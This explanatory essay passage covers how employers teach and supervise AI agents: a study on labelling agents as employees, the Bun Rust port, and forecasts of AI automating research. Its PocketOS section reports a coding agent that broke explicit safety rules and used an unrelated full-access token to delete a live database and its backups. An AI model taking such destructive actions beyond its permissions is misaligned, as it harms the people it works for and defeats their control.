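Among people who spend more than ten hours a week supervising AI, 39.3% said it takes more effort than a new hire, compared with 27.8% of those who spend less than an hour. Founder Reports concludes that experience makes people recognise the true effort. It is equally possible that people whose tasks suit AI badly have to spend more hours supervising it. Among those who use AI several times a day, 56.1% said it takes at least as much effort as a new hire, slightly below the overall figure.

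An hour spent teaching an agent may not be worth the same as an hour spent training a clerk. If an employer spends 40 hours teaching an agent a procedure and ten offices use the skill, the teaching time averages four hours per office, while ten new clerks would each need training. But a clerk keeps learning after the training ends, which an agent with frozen weights doesn't do by itself.

### Agents as "employees"

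Some companies give an AI agent a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects how carefully managers check the agent's work. Wiles is at Boston University, and the other three researchers work for a research institute of the consultancy BCG. Of the 1,261 human resources and finance managers they surveyed, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said AI agents appear on their company's organisation chart.

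In the experiment, 813 of the managers had 20 minutes to review five documents with built-in errors. Managers in human resources reviewed job descriptions and those in finance reviewed budgets. The researchers varied only whether they described the documents as drafted by an AI tool that the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 that reported to the manager, or a human employee called Alex.

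Across all the managers, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. It did matter to managers whose own companies already list agents on a chart. The figures in the last column combine the average for the "AI tool" group with the estimated effect of the label:

| Managers at companies with agents on a chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
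| Asked for another review when it could cost them money | 50% | 72% |
| Share of responsibility given to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Share of responsibility given to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

Press reports quote the fall in accuracy as a 16% decline. Some of the extra requests for review were sensible, because the researchers paid managers who requested review after catching fewer than half of the errors and penalised those who requested it after catching most. Calling the drafter a human employee did not lower accuracy, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain the result.

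This result appears only in a subgroup, so it needs to be replicated. If the 23% figure also holds among the 813 managers, the subgroup contains about 190 of them, or roughly 60 per label. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern. But the companies chose whether to put agents on a chart, so the experiment can't show that the chart made their managers respond to the label.

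In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026), Wiles compares the effect to naming a spreadsheet. People normally blame themselves for a mistake in a spreadsheet, but if they called it Steve, they might come to think Steve had made the mistake. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart* that one manager described much the same thing with an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake. The company can't discipline Kevin, so nobody has a reason to be more careful next time.

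Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its errors. The experiment didn't test whether this restores careful checking, and choosing the owner can be difficult. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) gives the example of an agent that explains parental leave rules, works out whether an employee qualifies, suggests a plan and starts the request. If the employee gets the wrong leave, the fault could lie with human resources, IT, the compliance team or whoever runs the leave process. An employer has to decide who is responsible before the first mistake.

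### The PocketOS deletion

Access rights set a limit on how much damage an agent can do, however well or badly somebody has taught it. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that provides software to car rental businesses. Aquino describes the sequence, mostly from the account of the founder, Jeremy Crane:

1. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It found that some login details didn't match.
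2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It looked for a way to do so and found an access token, a kind of digital key, in a file unrelated to the task. The token allowed every operation on the account, including deletion.
4. It sent the command. Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation, and the volume had the same name in staging and in the live system. The live database disappeared along with its backups.

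The deletion took nine seconds. Thirty hours later Crane was still working to restore service, and PocketOS's customers had lost reservation records.

Crane had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, but they didn't prevent the deletion. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not read Railway's documentation. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

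Better instructions make such breaches rarer but don't rule them out. If an agent breaks a safety rule once in 100,000 actions, a company whose agents take 2,000 actions a day should expect a breach about every 50 days. A token that worked only in staging would have protected PocketOS's live data, as would a confirmation step that the agent couldn't complete by itself. A backup stored elsewhere would have made the lost data recoverable. Crane put most of the blame on Railway.

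A computer-use agent that works through a clerk's login has all of the clerk's permissions, which may include approving payments as well as filing claims. A separate account with only the permissions needed for claims is safer, but setting it up may take longer than recording the demonstration.

### A fast rewrite

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Jarred Sumner, reports that Claude, an AI agent supervised by one engineer, ported Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun is a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, and it had 535,496 lines of Zig code. Sumner, who created Bun, thought a small team would need a full year to rewrite it in another language, as quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*

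Sumner wrote that Anthropic's Claude Code had run on the new Rust version since 17 June and that, apart from a 10% faster start on Linux, "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) examined an installed copy and found signs that it contained the Rust version.

The port started from a working program, which is an unusually complete specification. Nobody has to write down how the new version should behave in some odd case, because the agent can run the old version and see. The old program also provides the check. For any input x, the agent can compare the two outputs and look for cases where

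$$f_{\text{new}}(x) \ne f_{\text{old}}(x).$$

A test suite, a collection of inputs with their expected results, supplies thousands of such cases. The agent can run them all without taking up a person's time, and each failure shows it where to look. Rust's compiler adds another automatic check by rejecting many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun. According to Willison, Sumner's method also included trial runs and adversarial review, in which a reviewer tries to find faults in the work.

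Speed removes a further problem with rewrites. While a team works on the new version, colleagues keep adding features to the old one, and the team has to rewrite those too. If M is the time needed for the original program and every month of delay adds g months of work, the total is

$$T = \frac{M}{1-g}.$$

With M = 9 months and g = 0.5, the rewrite takes 18 months, which is about how long The Pragmatic Engineer says a nine-month estimate usually turns out to take. Agents that work 33 times as fast (roughly the ratio of a year to 11 days) reduce g to about 0.015, so the new features add less than 2% to the job.

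Bun had other advantages. Anthropic had bought it in December 2025, and Sumner used a version of Claude Fable 5 that wasn't yet public. Sumner had written Bun's first lines in 2021, so he was the expert, the supervisor and the person responsible. A company that wants an agent to file expense claims first has to bring together the people who fill those roles.

### Why office work is harder to check

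Most office work has no earlier version to check the result against. Last month's sales report shows the format for this month's report but not the correct figures. Two good reports may also be worded differently, and a client dinner charged to the wrong budget looks fine until someone in finance objects.

For some routine work, employers can check a new system by comparing its output with that of the old process. Companies that change payroll systems commonly run the old and new ones side by side for a few pay periods and compare the payslips. An employer could test an agent in a similar way by giving it the receipts from last year's expense claims and comparing its claims with the ones that finance approved.

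Suppose the archive holds 1,000 claims, of which 2% contain a mistake that the reviewer missed, and the agent gets 5% wrong. The two will disagree on about 70 claims, and a person needs to check only those. Some will be old human errors, which are useful to find. The comparison won't reveal mistakes that the agent and the archive share, and it will count the agent as wrong when a rule has changed since last year and the agent follows the new version. It also requires structured records, which many offices keep only for money.

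### Patel's shorter forecast

Much of this work exists because agents don't learn a job by doing it. If they soon could, an employer might do better to wait. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this inability would delay AI's economic effect. Patel wrote that people become valuable at work by building up context and learning from their own failures, which a frozen model can't do. Patel compared teaching a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next, who has never played either. Skills and memories are, in effect, a more careful version of those notes. That summer Patel gave a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast.

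In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, much sooner than Patel previously expected.

One reason is AI's progress in mathematics. Models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and in autumn 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research suits these models even better than mathematics does, because a laboratory mainly needs to know whether a new method makes training more efficient, and it can measure that. Patel also cites evidence that AI has begun to take on this work. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that by August Claude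 led more than 26% of its research and development work, up from under 1% in February.

Patel (2026) maintains the earlier argument about workplaces in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. When a reader who uses AI at work every day objected to the essay that "this is not what I am seeing at all", Patel replied that the models' missing learning abilities do impair their productivity, and that GPT-6 could not automate all white-collar work. The new forecast depends on AI speeding up AI research, which would then produce systems without today's limits. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects AI research to become fully automated around 2027, followed by AI that learns quickly from all sorts of experience.

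### The case for a longer wait

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10–20% chance that within three years AI would set off a long run of accelerating progress without more computing power or new real-world data. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

The dispute is over whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of research efficiency takes six months. If each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 27 months. If each takes 120% as long, they take 13 years. Erdil thinks the evidence so far isn't strong enough to justify much confidence in the faster case. Success in mathematics shows that models can solve well-defined problems, but it is weaker evidence of how many improvements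 remain to be found with the same computers.

Erdil also now expects automation to come sooner than before. In a 2025 interview, Patel challenged Erdil on why fully automating remote work should take another 30 years. On an Epoch AI podcast, Erdil conceded that some predictions made in 2023 had been too conservative, notably about mathematics. These revisions make the longest forecasts less convincing, though they don't show that the shortest ones are right.

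Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, expects models to be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that experiments will become much easier but that the models won't become dramatically different in nature. If that is right, agents may get much better at their tasks and still need someone to teach them the local rules.

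In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, however fast AI models improve. In his view, people can give agents any task they understand well enough to specify, and they keep the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to define. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all of the code. They release products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is still unclear.

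Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people now expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the world. Surveys of companies are consistent with either fast or slow adoption. In Glean's survey, 75% of workers said AI makes them more productive, but only 13% said their organisation performs significantly better. According to BCG, the share of organisations that use AI to reshape whole workflows or invent new business models rose from 22% in 2025 to 42% in 2026. Both sets of figures come from consultancies and software companies, and neither measures output. A speaker on another Epoch AI podcast thought that AI was spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks hadn't appeared.

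Agents that learned on the job would save an employer most of the recording and much of the updating. The employer would still have to decide what the agents may open, whose data they may keep and who is responsible for them. An employer that waits for such agents also loses the time that current ones could save. If the time spent teaching an agent is recovered within a few expense claims, the teaching makes sense even if a better agent arrives next year. For a report that the company produces once a year, Patel's forecast is a good reason to wait.
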